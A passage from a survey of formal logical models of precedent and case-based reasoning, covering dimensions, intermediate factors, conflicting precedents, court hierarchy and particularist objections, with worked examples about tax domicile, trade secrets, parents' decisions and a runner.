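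Horty first suggested two repairs. One bars a court from relying on any dimension already addressed by an applicable rule that supports the opposite outcome. The 12-month rule applies to the new taxpayer, so the court may not cite the length of his stay against him. It could cite the house or the fact that he earned at most 75% of his income abroad, but both also held in the precedent, so it has to find change. The other allows only acceptable grounds, such as those whose reference values are salient. If one year and three years are salient but two years is not, the court cannot draw a line at 24 months. But two years seems as natural a cutoff as one, so the results would depend heavily on who decided which values count as salient.

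In *Modifying the reason model* (2020), Horty changed the reason model so that it stays distinct from the result model. A court that says 12 months is enough implies that 24 months is not too short, even though nobody in its case could have objected that the stay was only 24 months. The modified model accounts for this implication and, as Prakken notes, avoids the counterintuitive result, so the taxpayer with 24 months and 75% wins a finding of change.

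### Deciding which side a number favours

Rigoni developed a different solution in *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent*. He gives each dimension a switching point, a value or range of values at which it stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other. A stay of 24 months can then be a reason for change or a reason against it, but not both. Rigoni thinks dimensions matter mainly because they rank reasons for the same side. Two years abroad is a stronger reason for change than one year, so a decision that one year outweighs the house implies that two years does too.

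Prakken (2021) objects that switching points are hard to specify. Whether earning 60% of one's income abroad favours a change of domicile may depend on the rest of the case, but hardly anyone would dispute that 70% favours it more than 60% does. His alternative therefore uses only the orderings. A precedent forces its outcome whenever the new case is at least as favourable to that outcome as the precedent's rule requires on every dimension the rule mentions, whatever the new case's values on the other dimensions.

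To compare the proposals, suppose that tax experts have set these switching points: 12 months or more favours change and 6 months or fewer favours no change, while 60% or more favours change and 30% or less favours no change. Values in between favour neither side. Three taxpayers have each spent 24 months abroad and kept their houses, but they earned different shares of their income there. With the 30-month decision as the only precedent, and "at least 12 months" as its ground, the models give these answers:

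| Share earned abroad | Result model | Rigoni's switching points | Prakken's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Open | Change | Change |
| 50% | Open | Change | Change |
| 25% | Open | Open | Change |

The result model leaves all three cases open because 24 months is less than 30. With switching points, 50% is neutral and gives the court no new reason against change, but 25% gives it one, so the court may distinguish the precedent in that case. If the experts had decided that anything below 60% favours no change, the 50% case would be open too. Prakken's alternative forces change even at 25%, because the rule mentions only the length of the stay.

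That last answer is hard to accept, since the court in the precedent did not have to consider someone who earned so little abroad. Prakken acknowledges the problem and considers two ways to loosen the model. The first would let a court distinguish a precedent when the new case has a less favourable value on a dimension the precedent's rule does not mention. This would in effect add the precedent's actual 60% to its rule, and courts could no longer leave a dimension out. The second would let a court distinguish on any value on an unmentioned dimension. A court could then distinguish the precedent because the new taxpayer earned 75% abroad, although this strengthens his case. Prakken suggests a compromise for future work, in which experts may, but need not, say which side a value favours.

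The more a model can distinguish, the more information someone has to supply. The result model needs only the orderings, which are usually obvious. Horty's reason models also need a reference value for each reason a court relied on, which judgments often do not state. Switching points require general assessments of every dimension in advance, but Rissland and Ashley thought judges should make these assessments in particular cases. Prakken's alternative needs less of this knowledge but produces coarser verdicts, and he says only realistic applications can show whether it is easier to use.

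Bench-Capon would keep numbers out of the theory of precedent. He and Katie Atkinson use dimensions at an earlier stage, to decide which factors are present. For example, someone would first decide whether 24 months is a long absence, and the court would then weigh the long absence as an ordinary factor. This keeps the logic simple, but much of the dispute may be about whether the absence was long.

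### Decisions about intermediate factors

"Long absence" and "well behaved" are open-textured predicates, meaning that their definitions do not settle in advance everything they apply to. Courts and parents often reason through such predicates instead of moving directly from the facts to an outcome. Canavotto and Horty (2023), in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, distinguish three kinds of factor. Nobody disputes whether a base-level factor applies. An intermediate factor is an abstract consideration that more basic factors support and that bears on the outcome. An issue is so close to the outcome that the rest of the argument is just deduction, as when a plaintiff wins by establishing every element of a claim.

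In their model, a decision about an intermediate factor can be a precedent in its own right. They return to Jack and Jo, the parents from Horty's television example, who are now deciding when their children may have ice cream. The parents agree on how the relevant factors are related:

- Folding clothes and making the bed count towards having tidied the room, and throwing toys on the floor counts against it.
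- Tidying the room counts as behaving well at home.
- Being inattentive in class and interrupting the teacher count as misbehaving at school, and handing in homework counts against that description.
- Behaving well at home favours ice cream, and misbehaving at school favours refusing it.

Emma has folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she has thrown toys on the floor and been inattentive in class. Jo decides that Emma tidied her room, because the clothes matter more than the toys. She also decides that Emma misbehaved at school, because the inattention matters more than the homework. Jo lets Emma have ice cream because good behaviour at home outweighs misbehaviour at school.

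Max then asks Jack for ice cream. Max has made his bed and interrupted his teacher. Making the bed is the only factor bearing on whether he tidied his room, so he behaved well at home. Interrupting the teacher is the only factor bearing on his conduct at school, so he misbehaved there. Jack has to say yes, because refusing on account of the misbehaviour would mean ranking it above good behaviour at home, and Jo has already ranked them the other way.

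A flat comparison leads to a different result. Canavotto and Horty flatten Emma's case by removing the intermediate factors and connecting each base-level factor directly to the outcome it favours. Jo's decision then shows only that folding clothes outweighs throwing toys and being inattentive. Max did none of these things, so his case shares no base-level factor with Emma's, and Jack is free to refuse.

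### Combining precedents from different levels

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*, extend the result model in a similar way. Their definition works down the hierarchy. A factor is forced in a new case if it is already established there. An abstract factor is also forced if some precedent accepted it and

- every factor supporting it in the precedent is established or forced in the new case, and
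- every factor opposing it that is established or forced in the new case was also present in the precedent.

The definition is recursive, but each application moves to a lower level, and the recursion ends at the base-level factors, which depend on the facts and not on precedent.

This lets several precedents combine to force an outcome. In one of their trade secret examples, a plaintiff won because she had a trade secret and a confidential relationship with the defendant, even though the information was legitimately obtainable. In a second case, a court held that information was a trade secret because its owner had tried to keep it secret, although it was known or available elsewhere. A third plaintiff then shows that she had a confidential relationship and tried to keep her information secret. The second precedent establishes that she had a trade secret, and the first then requires that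 she win. This holds even if the plaintiff in the second case lost for an unrelated reason.

The models also need a rule for factors whose presence is still undecided. Under the 2023 definition, an undecided opposing factor does not prevent a precedent from forcing a conclusion, so that conclusion may lapse once a court finds that the factor is present. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, 2025) instead requires the court to establish that any opposing factor the precedent lacked is also absent from the new case. New information then never removes a forced conclusion, but precedents force fewer conclusions while the facts are incomplete.

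### Whether issues are enough

The trade secret example does not need intermediate factors, because whether the plaintiff has a trade secret is one of the issues in CATO's hierarchy. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Precedential Constraint*, defend the issue-by-issue approach as closer to legal practice, and Bench-Capon later argued that the hierarchy should go no further than issues. He thinks issues belong to the law because statutes, leading precedents and authoritative commentaries state them, and judges have to resolve them. In his view, analysts devise intermediate factors to describe how judges reason, and there is no suggestion that judges would recognise them.

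Bench-Capon's more damaging argument is that factors grouped under the same heading can differ in strength. Suppose we group security measures under "protection", and reverse engineering and competitors' knowledge under "availability". *Mason*, the dispute about the cocktail recipe, then ranks protection above availability, so the information in *MBL*, which competitors already knew, should also have counted as valuable. But MBL lost, because competitors' knowledge weighs more than reverse engineering. Likewise, interrupting the teacher may be worse than being inattentive. Bench-Capon concludes that Jo's decision about Emma does not bind Jack, and that we learn how making the bed compares with interrupting the teacher only when a parent decides a case like Max's.

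Canavotto and Horty do not dispute his account of trade secret law. They reply that they want to understand normative reasoning more widely, including in AI ethics, and that people in other areas often agree on intermediate factors. A family can agree, for example, that making the bed is part of tidying a room. Decisions based on a hierarchy that nobody accepts would have little force, but so would decisions based on base-level factors that nobody accepts. Folding clothes can substitute for making the bed because both help to make the room tidy, so intermediate factors are more than an analyst's way of grouping things.

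This answers the objection that intermediate factors are not real, but not the objection about strength, which van Woerkom addresses more directly. He reads a hierarchy as an assumption that, at each level, it matters whether a factor applies but not why. For example, a judge considering bail may need to know only whether the defendant is likely to reoffend, not the reasons for that assessment. If the reasons do matter, the hierarchy should link them directly to the outcome. In the ice cream example, the parents could add a direct link from interrupting the teacher to refusing ice cream. Max's case would then contain an opposing factor that Emma's lacked, and Jack could refuse.

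That reply is good in principle, but the parents must know about the difference in strength before Max asks. Someone who grouped reverse engineering with competitors' knowledge would have discovered the mistake only when *MBL* reached court. Hierarchical constraint therefore seems safest where people, such as a family or a machine's designers, have deliberately agreed to treat everything under a heading alike, and riskiest where an analyst has inferred the headings from past judgments.

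Intermediate factors can be useful even if they don't constrain anyone. Bench-Capon himself wants them for explanation. Saying only that security measures outweighed reverse engineering in *Mason* is not very informative. It helps to add that the question was whether the plaintiff had protected the information well enough, given how available it was.

### When a helpful fact is not a reason

Flattening can also make a precedent binding when it would not be under the hierarchy. Suppose Emma has folded her clothes, handed in her homework and been inattentive in class, but has not thrown any toys. This time Jo decides that the homework outweighs the inattention, so Emma behaved well at school. Jo lets Emma have ice cream because Emma behaved well at home. Max has also folded his clothes and been inattentive, but he hasn't handed in his homework. Under the hierarchy, Max misbehaved at school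 and Emma did not, so Jack may refuse him ice cream. Canavotto and Horty's flattening method turns Jo's decision into a ranking of folded clothes above inattention, which would require Jack to let Max have it.

Bench-Capon thinks Canavotto and Horty have flattened the decision wrongly. He argues that the homework neutralised the inattention, so the flat ground should include both the clothes and the homework, and Max has only the clothes. Canavotto and Horty answer that parents expect children to hand in their homework and don't reward them for it. They treat the homework as what Dancy calls an enabler, a fact that is not itself a reason but allows something else to be one. It stops Emma's conduct at school from counting against her, but it does not count in favour of ice cream.

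Both sides agree that Jack should be free to refuse. Canavotto and Horty concede that the standard reason model cannot represent the distinction between reasons and enablers, and they suggest adding it. But we can identify the homework as an enabler only from its place in the hierarchy, so someone who compares cases by their base-level factors may still need the hierarchy to work out the basis for the earlier decision.

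### Hierarchies with numbers in them

Van Woerkom also combines the two extensions, so that an intermediate factor can have degrees. A precedent then limits the range of acceptable values instead of requiring a yes-or-no answer. In his example, one court gave a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence a score of 5 out of 10 for her risk of reoffending, and another gave a 20-year-old man with four prior offences a score of 8. A 25-year-old woman with two prior offences must receive at least 5, because she is younger than the first defendant and has more prior offences. She can receive at most 8, because she is older than the second defendant, has fewer prior offences and is not male.

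Earlier decisions can limit her bail even if her exact score is unsettled. Suppose a defendant with a score of 2, a low risk of flight and an 80% record of appearing for trial had bail set at $2,500. Another defendant, with a score of 9, a high risk of flight and a 30% record, had bail set at $20,000. If the 25-year-old has a low risk of flight and a 50% record, she falls between them on every dimension, so her bail must be between $2,500 and $20,000. Each further decision could narrow this wide range.

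Degrees partly meet Bench-Capon's objection about strength, since a judge no longer has to treat every risk of reoffending alike. But experts have to supply more knowledge. Someone must decide that being male raises the score, which many people would contest. Some dimensions may also need more than one ordering. For the risk of reoffending, university might rank above school and school above no education, while for the risk of flight it might matter only whether the defendant has had any education. Van Woerkom gives each dimension a single ordering, so he has to enter education twice. The experts must also specify every link and the side it supports, and they can make mistakes. When van Woerkom and colleagues copied part of CATO's hierarchy, they found that one link in a published diagram pointed to the wrong side, probably because of a typing error.

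## Precedents that conflict

Two parents who share authority can set conflicting precedents if they don't tell each other what they decided. Suppose that on two school nights in a row their child has done the homework but not the chores, so the facts are {f1, g1} both times. On the first night, the mother allows television because of the homework. On the second, the father, unaware of her decision, refuses it because it is a school night. Her decision implies {g1} < {f1} and his implies {f1} < {g1}, so their case base is inconsistent.

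The reason model now gives no guidance. It permits a decision only if adding it leaves the case base consistent. No later decision can remove the contradiction between these two precedents, so the definition, taken literally, would forbid every decision on later evenings, even refusing a rude child who has done no work. A family could perhaps avoid such conflicts by talking more, but courts have too many precedents to rule them out.

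### Adding no new contradictions

In 2011 Horty sketched a weaker requirement, that a court should add no new inconsistencies to those it inherits. Canavotto worked out its consequences in 2022. Let inc(Γ) be the set of pairs of reasons that the case base Γ ranks in both directions. A court may decide facts X for side s on the basis of rule r exactly when

inc(Γ ∪ {⟨X, r, s⟩}) ⊆ inc(Γ).

If Γ is consistent, inc(Γ) is empty and this is the original requirement. For the two parents, inc(Γ) contains a single pair, {f1} and {g1}, and their decisions still settle a good deal:

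| Later evening | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Homework, school night | Either outcome |
| Homework and chores, school night | Allow |
| Homework, school night and rudeness | Refuse |
| Homework and chores, school night and rudeness | Either outcome, but not because of the homework alone or the school night alone |

On the evening with homework and chores, the only ground for refusing is the school night. Refusing for that reason would rank {f1, f2} below {g1}. The mother's decision already ranked them the other way, and the father's decision did not compare them, because the child had not done the chores on his evening. Refusing would therefore create a new inconsistency. The same reasoning, with the parents' roles exchanged, requires a refusal when the child has done the homework but been rude. Of the sixteen combinations of the four household factors, the two contradictory decisions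 settle six. They cancel each other out only in the combination that both parents faced.

Canavotto explains the mechanism in a second paper, published in the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023). A precedent conflicts with a proposed decision if the two together fail the quick check for consistency. A precedent supports a proposed decision if it had the same outcome, the decision's ground includes the precedent's, and the new case contains no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. The rule forbids a decision exactly when at least one precedent conflicts with it and none supports it. With 200 precedents for the other side and 100 for the decision's own side, checking a decision takes at most 400 comparisons.

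A court always has some permissible ground for its decision, so it never has to decide for both sides at once. To check whether it must decide for one side, it can test the strongest decision for each, which cites every factor in that side's favour. If precedents support only one of these decisions, the court must decide for that side. If they support neither or both, it may choose. Canavotto acknowledges that when precedents support both, the model ignores the competing requirements.

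This treats a question that two people have answered in opposite ways as if nobody had answered it. It also lets the disagreement last forever. If the mother allows television again on the same facts and for the same reason, she adds no ranking beyond those in her first decision, so the question is still unsettled the next time such an evening comes.

Canavotto suggests a way to choose between permissible decisions that each contradict some precedent. One decision is better than another if fewer precedents conflict with it and at least as many support it. After the mother's second decision, two precedents would support permission and one would support refusal, so permission would be the better decision. But the mother may have made more decisions only because she was at home more often, which is a poor reason for her view to prevail.

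### Working from the consistent parts

One could also remove enough cases to make the rest consistent. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, calculated how many cases would have to be removed from several datasets, treating each record as a precedent under the result model. They would have to remove at least 1,010 cases from a sample of 6,000 US Supreme Court cases, and at least 1,268 from 6,000 records of convicted offenders, labelled by whether they reoffended. Some of these conflicts may come from facts that the data left out, but a sixth or a fifth of the precedents is a lot to discard. For the parents, deleting either decision would restore consistency, and nothing in the logic favours one deletion over the other.

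We could avoid that choice by accepting only what all the largest consistent parts of the case base require. This resembles the agreement account of "ought" in default logic. Here the largest consistent parts are the mother's decision alone and the father's alone. The two never force the same outcome on any evening, so the child could not rely even on having done both the homework and the chores.

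Canavotto's rule is less cautious. A single case never contradicts itself, so every precedent belongs to some consistent part. Her rule therefore requires an outcome exactly when some consistent part forces it and none forces the opposite. This seems to use the parents' decisions better, since the father has never said that the school night outweighs homework and chores together.

*Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2021) selects cases differently, using a system based on competing arguments. It keeps only the cases it classes as "surprising" or "sufficient", and proves that the resulting method is cautiously monotonic, meaning that adding a case with the outcome the method already predicts does not change its other predictions. This also provides a principled way to treat noise in the case base.

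Peters and colleagues prefer to keep every case and measure how well the other cases support it. For a precedent c, let a be the number of cases with the same outcome that are at least as strong for that outcome as c, counting c itself. Let d be the number of cases that are at least as strong for that outcome but had the opposite one. The simplest measure of c's "authoritativeness" is a/(a + d). This ignores how common such cases are, so they also combine it with a/n, where n is the size of the case base. When they used the combined measure to choose which precedents to cite in the Supreme Court data, the number of cited precedents that forced the wrong outcome fell from 62,600 to 16.

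Each parent's decision at first scores 1/2 on the simple measure. If the mother then allows television on a school night after homework and chores, the score of her first decision rises to 2/3 while the father's stays at 1/2, although he might well have agreed with her about the easier case. Counting decisions this way is reasonable if the aim is to find out how people usually decide, but a court wouldn't follow a hundred county court judgments over one from the Supreme Court.

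### Rank, time and overruling

In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) add courts and dates to the model. They specify how courts rank and which courts bind themselves as well as lower courts. When precedents conflict, a court follows the most recent decision of the highest court, subject to two exceptions.

One exception is overruling, which happens when a higher court, or the same court using a power to depart from its own decisions, decides against a precedent that applied to the case. The other is a decision made *per incuriam*, in ignorance of a binding authority. A court may disregard its own *per incuriam* decisions, but not those of a higher court. Di Florio and colleagues cite *Cassell v Broome*, which held that the Court of Appeal remained bound by a House of Lords decision even if that decision was *per incuriam*.

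Their worked example has five precedents, listed here from earliest to latest, with trade secret factors replacing the original letters. In all five, the plaintiff took security measures and the product could be reverse engineered.

| Case | Court | Plaintiff's further factor | Had the plaintiff disclosed the secret? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supreme Court | None | Yes | Plaintiff |
| 2 | Court of Appeal | Sole manufacturer | Yes | Plaintiff |
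| 3 | Supreme Court | Sole manufacturer | Yes | Defendant |
| 4 | Court of Appeal | None | Yes | Plaintiff |
| 5 | Court of Appeal | Defendant used deception | No | Defendant |
| New | High Court | Defendant used deception | Yes | ? |

By *a fortiori* reasoning, only cases 1, 4 and 5 apply to the new dispute. The plaintiffs in cases 1 and 4 won without showing deception, so the new plaintiff, who can show it, should win too. But the plaintiff in case 5 lost even though she had kept her secret, so the new plaintiff, who disclosed his, should lose.

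In case 3 the Supreme Court used its power to depart from its own decisions and overruled case 1 by finding against a plaintiff with a stronger claim. The Court of Appeal then ignored case 3 when it decided case 4, which makes case 4 *per incuriam*. The Court of Appeal was therefore entitled to disregard case 4 when it decided case 5, but the High Court is not, because it ranks below the Court of Appeal. Cases 4 and 5 therefore both bind the High Court. Since they come from the same court, the later decision, case 5, prevails and the defendant wins.

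Counting precedents would favour the plaintiff. If every court relied on all the winner's factors, two precedents support a decision for the new plaintiff on both of his factors, and one supports a decision for the defendant. The rank-and-time rule gives the opposite result because it depends on who decided each case and when.

In the 2024 version, a decision can overrule a precedent even if the overruling decision was itself *per incuriam*. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (October 2025) corrects this. If the Court of Appeal contradicts a High Court precedent but ignores a binding Supreme Court decision, it does not overrule the precedent. A court also does not act *per incuriam* by departing from a precedent that another court had already validly overruled. Checking one decision may require checking another, but this process always ends. In the paper's main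 example, six precedents apply to a High Court case, four for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. The defendant wins under one Supreme Court decision, because each of the other precedents is overruled, outranked, *per incuriam* or from a court that does not bind the High Court.

The 2025 paper also gives a formal language in which "this outcome is forced" can be written as a formula, with a proof system that is sound and complete for these models. This could eventually help verify the output of programs that predict judgments.

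Gabriel Broughton's 2019 model of precedent already included court rank and time, but in it no precedent binds once any decision in the case base has violated a higher court's authority. Di Florio and colleagues treat the offending decision as *per incuriam*, so the other precedents still bind. Under their rule, a conflict stays unresolved only if the highest court decided both ways at the same time. They count decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous if the court in the later case could not yet have read the reasons for the earlier decision.

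### Priorities between whole cases

*Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2026) represents each precedent as a small defeasible theory, with facts, rules and priorities from which the outcome follows. The rules can express duties between the parties, such as a defendant's duty to pay the plaintiff unless the contract is void. This preserves much more of a court's reasoning than a single rule does.

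To decide a new dispute, the account selects the precedents most similar to it. If they disagree, a side wins only if each of these precedents against it has lower priority than some precedent in its favour. Otherwise the dispute remains undecided. Rotolo and colleagues take the priorities as given, but suggest that they could reflect the rank of the courts or the values that the decisions promote.

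They measure similarity by counting the conclusions that two sets of facts share, and do not assume which side a factor favours. This can waste information. Suppose both parents reason from the same rules and differ only about which is stronger. An evening with homework and chores is then equally similar to both decisions, so it stays undecided unless one decision has priority. If the father's decision has priority, the child must go without television, although the chores strengthen the child's case and the father has never weighed them. Canavotto's rule gives the more sensible answer here without relying on either decision having priority.

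### Who has authority in the household?

The rank-and-time rule also depends on information from outside the logic. Here the parents are treated as courts and the childminder as a court below them, and the mother decided first. The table applies the 2025 version of the rule to four ways of arranging the parents' authority. In the first two rows, each parent is also bound by his or her own decisions.

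| Arrangement | Homework only: parents deciding | Homework only: childminder deciding | Homework and chores: anyone deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother ranks above father | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Father ranks above mother | Refuse | Refuse | Open |
| Joint authority, bound by its own decisions | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Joint authority, free to change its mind | Open | Refuse | Open |

The third row looks strange because the child gets different answers depending on who is in charge that evening. If the parents' decisions bind them both, the father's refusal was *per incuriam*, so the parents may disregard it and must follow the mother's decision. The childminder has no power to disregard it and must follow the later decision, which is the father's. That restriction makes sense for a lower court, which should not tell higher courts that they made a mistake.

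As the last column shows, overruling the mother's whole decision discards her ranking of homework and chores together above a school night. The father never rejected that ranking, and Canavotto's rule would have kept it.

Di Florio and colleagues justify preferring later decisions by pointing out that political, economic or social changes may have changed a court's approach. That is a good reason when decades separate two judgments, but nothing relevant changed between the evening when the mother decided and the evening when the father did. If the parents still want the later decision to prevail, they need another reason, such as an agreement that whoever decides last speaks for both.

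## Whether a reason can change sides: the particularist objection

The parents who gave conflicting answers disagreed about how much a school night matters, but both treated it as a reason to refuse. Jonathan Dancy, a British moral philosopher, thinks it may not always be one. According to his holism about reasons, a consideration that favours an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. According to the opposing view, atomism, a reason in one case supports the same side wherever it occurs. If holism is true of homework and school nights, a list that assigns each of them to a side in advance will be wrong in some cases.

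### From holism to particularism

In one of Dancy's examples, an object looks red to someone, which is normally a reason for her to believe that it is red. But if she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the object's looking red is a reason for her to believe that it is blue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason at all. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may lose all its force as a reason, rather than being outweighed. An appreciative audience enables the humour to count as a reason, and an overly sombre mood makes it count for more.

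Dancy argues from holism to particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on general principles. W. D. Ross had argued in 1930 that no exceptionless rule tells us what to do overall, but he thought that some features, such as being an act of gratitude, always count in an act's favour. Dancy rejects even these weaker principles. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, he describes moral principles as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

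### Horty's reply

Horty answered this argument in a 2007 paper that shares its title with his later book, *Reasons as Defaults*. General defaults can produce the variation that Dancy describes, because a default that holds in one context may be defeated or excluded in another. The drug example needs three defaults:

- δ1: the object looks red → it is red
- δ2: the object looks red and the observer has taken the drug → it is blue
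- δ3: the observer has taken the drug → Out(δ1)

Without the drug, only δ1 is triggered, so the observer concludes that the object is red. With the drug, δ3 excludes δ1, the only stable scenario is {δ2, δ3}, and she concludes that the object is blue. We could instead drop δ3 and rank δ2 above δ1, but then the object's appearance would still be a reason to think it red, though a defeated one. That seems wrong for someone who knows what the drug does. Either way, the same general defaults apply to both observers and only the facts differ, so holism does not by itself establish particularism.

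Dancy could object that no reason changes sides in this theory. The premise of δ2 is a compound, so the reason to believe that the object is blue is "it looks red and she has taken the drug". Dancy would say that the reason is just the red appearance, and that the drug is a background condition. But Horty doesn't need to win this dispute, because general defaults determine what the observer should believe however we divide the reason from its background.

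Other critics make the same point without default logic. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge note that Kant arguably accepted holism about happiness, since on his view happiness favours an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the categorical imperative. Yet few philosophers have believed in principles more firmly. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happen to hold are "cosmic accidents". Whether they are accidents depends on what goodness is. If being good is the same thing as being non-malicious pleasure, then the principle that pleasure counts only when it isn't malicious is not an accident.

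### An endless list of excluders

A particularist can accept all this and still doubt that anyone could finish writing the defaults. Finishing homework is a reason to let a child watch television, unless he copied it, neglected a sick brother to do it, or did it only after the childminder threatened him. We can add a default for each exception, but there may always be another exception. Richard Holton calls this kind of view principled particularism. On this view, every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Holton reads "lying is wrong" as saying that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", which means that no further principle supersedes this one given the facts.

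Default logic can work with an unfinished list, because the childminder can add an excluder later without rewriting the homework default. But nothing in the logic shows when an excluder is missing. Until someone adds a default about copying, copied homework supports allowing television just as much as the child's own work does.

McKeever and Ridge argue that the list must be finite, because otherwise a wise person could not judge new cases reliably. Their critics answer that even a wise person's skill may fail in utterly novel circumstances, which seems true of the wise people we know. Selim Berker raises a different difficulty for particularists, arguing that if no finite rule determines a verdict from the reasons in a case, it becomes unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything.

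The rejoinder about endless excluders therefore succeeds against anyone who claims to have a complete set of defaults. It is a much weaker objection to a theory of precedent, because courts have never claimed to have one and deal with exceptions when someone brings a case.

Particularists also need something like defaults. If any fact could be a reason in a suitable context, cruelty and the colour of someone's shoelaces would seem to have the same standing as reasons. Some particularists respond that cruelty is a default reason, which counts unless something prevents it, whereas shoelace colour counts only in special circumstances. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that most ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or too weak to help. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, concludes that default reasons cannot give particularism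 any special support, because how generally they hold depends on what the world happens to be like.

*Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (Cullity 2002) discusses a weak particularism that is more useful for factor-based models. On this view, some considerations vary in the side they favour and others do not. A model of precedent needs only the factors on its own list to be constant. Holism permits this, because it says only that any reason could count differently in some possible case. Dancy could be right about reasons in general even if each of CATO's 26 factors always favoured the same side in the trade secret disputes that reached a court.

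### Heat and rain

Besides fixed polarity, the models assume that adding a factor for one side never weakens that side. In a common example from the literature on combined reasons, heat and rain are each a reason for a runner not to go jogging. Prakken observes in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* that the two together may be less unpleasant than either alone, and so a weaker reason to stay at home. For another runner, warm rain may be so pleasant that it is a reason to go.

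Suppose the first runner treats her past decisions as precedents. On a hot, dry day she has not run for three days, which is a reason to run, but she stays at home because of the heat. Her decision yields

- {three days without a run} < {heat}
- {three days without a run} < {heat, rain}

She has never considered the second comparison, which follows only because {heat, rain} contains {heat}. A week later it is hot and raining, and again she has not run for three days. She would like to run, since the rain will keep her cool, but the reason model requires her to stay at home. The result model requires the same, although it is supposed to bind only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent was. She cannot distinguish the precedent by pointing to the rain, because rain counts in the model as a factor for staying at home.

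Two facts that each support a conclusion can together rule it out. Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* describes a party that John or Bill might attend, though they dislike each other and are rarely found together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that only John attends, a 10% chance that only Bill does, and a 1% chance that both do. The chance that exactly one attends is then 20%. Learning that John will be there raises it to about 91%, and so does learning that Bill will be there. Learning both facts reduces it to zero. A model that listed each man's attendance as a factor for "exactly one attends" would treat the two factors together as the strongest possible case for that conclusion, even though they rule it out.

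### The additive fallacy

Moral philosophers often make a related mistake when they argue from pairs of cases. In James Rachels's pair, a man will inherit a house if his young cousin dies, and he finds the boy unconscious in the bath. In one version he turns on the tap and drowns the boy. In the other the tap is already running, and he watches the boy drown. The man's conduct seems equally bad in both, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

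Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to this style of argument because factors interact, so a factor that makes no difference between two cases may make a large difference between two others. If factors multiply, for instance, changing one has no effect whenever another is zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), Kagan's lesson is that anyone who argues from cases needs some theory of how factors interact.

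The reason model does not add up weights, and it does not support Rachels's conclusion. If a court condemned the cousin in both versions, the model would record only that each act was bad enough to condemn on those facts, not how killing compares with letting die. It also allows two factors together to outweigh something that outweighs each of them separately. But the model still assumes that factors on the same side never weaken each other. The runner's precedent goes wrong because this assumption is false of heat and rain.

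### What the repairs cost

The table shows what the runner must do under several ways of recording heat and rain, given her decision on the hot, dry day. We assume that warm rain is still a slight reason for her to stay at home, so the right answers are to run in the first situation and stay at home in the second.

| How heat and rain are recorded | Hot and wet, no run for three days | Hot and wet, ran yesterday |
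|---|---|---|
| Two separate factors | Stay at home | Stay at home |
| Two factors, plus "hot and wet" as a factor for running | Open | Open |
| One factor, "hot and wet", in place of the two | Open | Stay at home |
| Intermediate factors, "overheated" and "chilled" | Open | Open |
| Exclusion, with priorities supplied by hand | Run | Stay at home |

The second row is the repair Horty and Bench-Capon suggested for the two symptoms that together indicate a different disease. It suits the runner who enjoys warm rain. For our runner, heat and rain together are a weaker reason to stay at home, but the repair treats them as a reason to run, so she could go running the day after a run just because it is hot and wet.

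CATO's factors have a similar problem. Restrictions on what outsiders may do with a secret (F12) favour the plaintiff, but their main effect is to make disclosure to those outsiders (F10) less harmful. Suppose a plaintiff took security measures, disclosed her secret under restrictions, and won even though her product could be reverse engineered. A second plaintiff took the same measures and told nobody, and her product could also be reverse engineered. Her case looks stronger, but the result model does not require her to win, because she lacks F12.

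Replacing the two factors with a single one avoids calling warm rain a reason to run. Brown (2014) argues in *The composition of reasons* that whole reasons are more fundamental than their parts, which gives this approach some philosophical support. But the runner can then no longer use her decisions about heat to decide about hot, wet days. If we treated every combination this way, we could no longer infer from a decision that homework is enough that homework and chores are enough, and *a fortiori* reasoning would disappear. If we do it only for factors that interfere with each other, someone has to identify them. CATO's 13 factors for the plaintiff form 78 pairs and 8,191 combinations of any size. A computer can list them, but as Prakken points out, someone still has to determine the strength of each combination separately.

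Intermediate factors can explain why heat and rain interfere. Heat supports "overheated" and rain opposes it, while rain supports "chilled" and heat opposes it. On the hot, wet day the runner can decide that she would be neither, which leaves no reason against running. A base-level factor can therefore help one side by one route and the other side by another, so its polarity is fixed only within each link. Deciding that she would be neither also removes the slight reason to stay at home, unless the intermediate factors come in degrees. To reason this way, she needs to know how heat and rain affect her, not just that she minds them less together.

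Nair recommends a similar move for theories that add weights. If a film is worth $20 to someone and a restaurant meal $15, together they justify crossing a bridge with a $25 toll, although neither does alone. But their values don't add if she can't do both. Nair suggests that only non-derivative reasons add, meaning reasons that do not get their force from other reasons. Heat is a derivative reason against running, so the jogging example is no longer a counterexample. But the film and the meal are also derivative reasons for crossing the bridge, since one directly supports watching the film and the other directly supports eating. The restricted principle therefore fails to explain the original case, where the values plainly do add.

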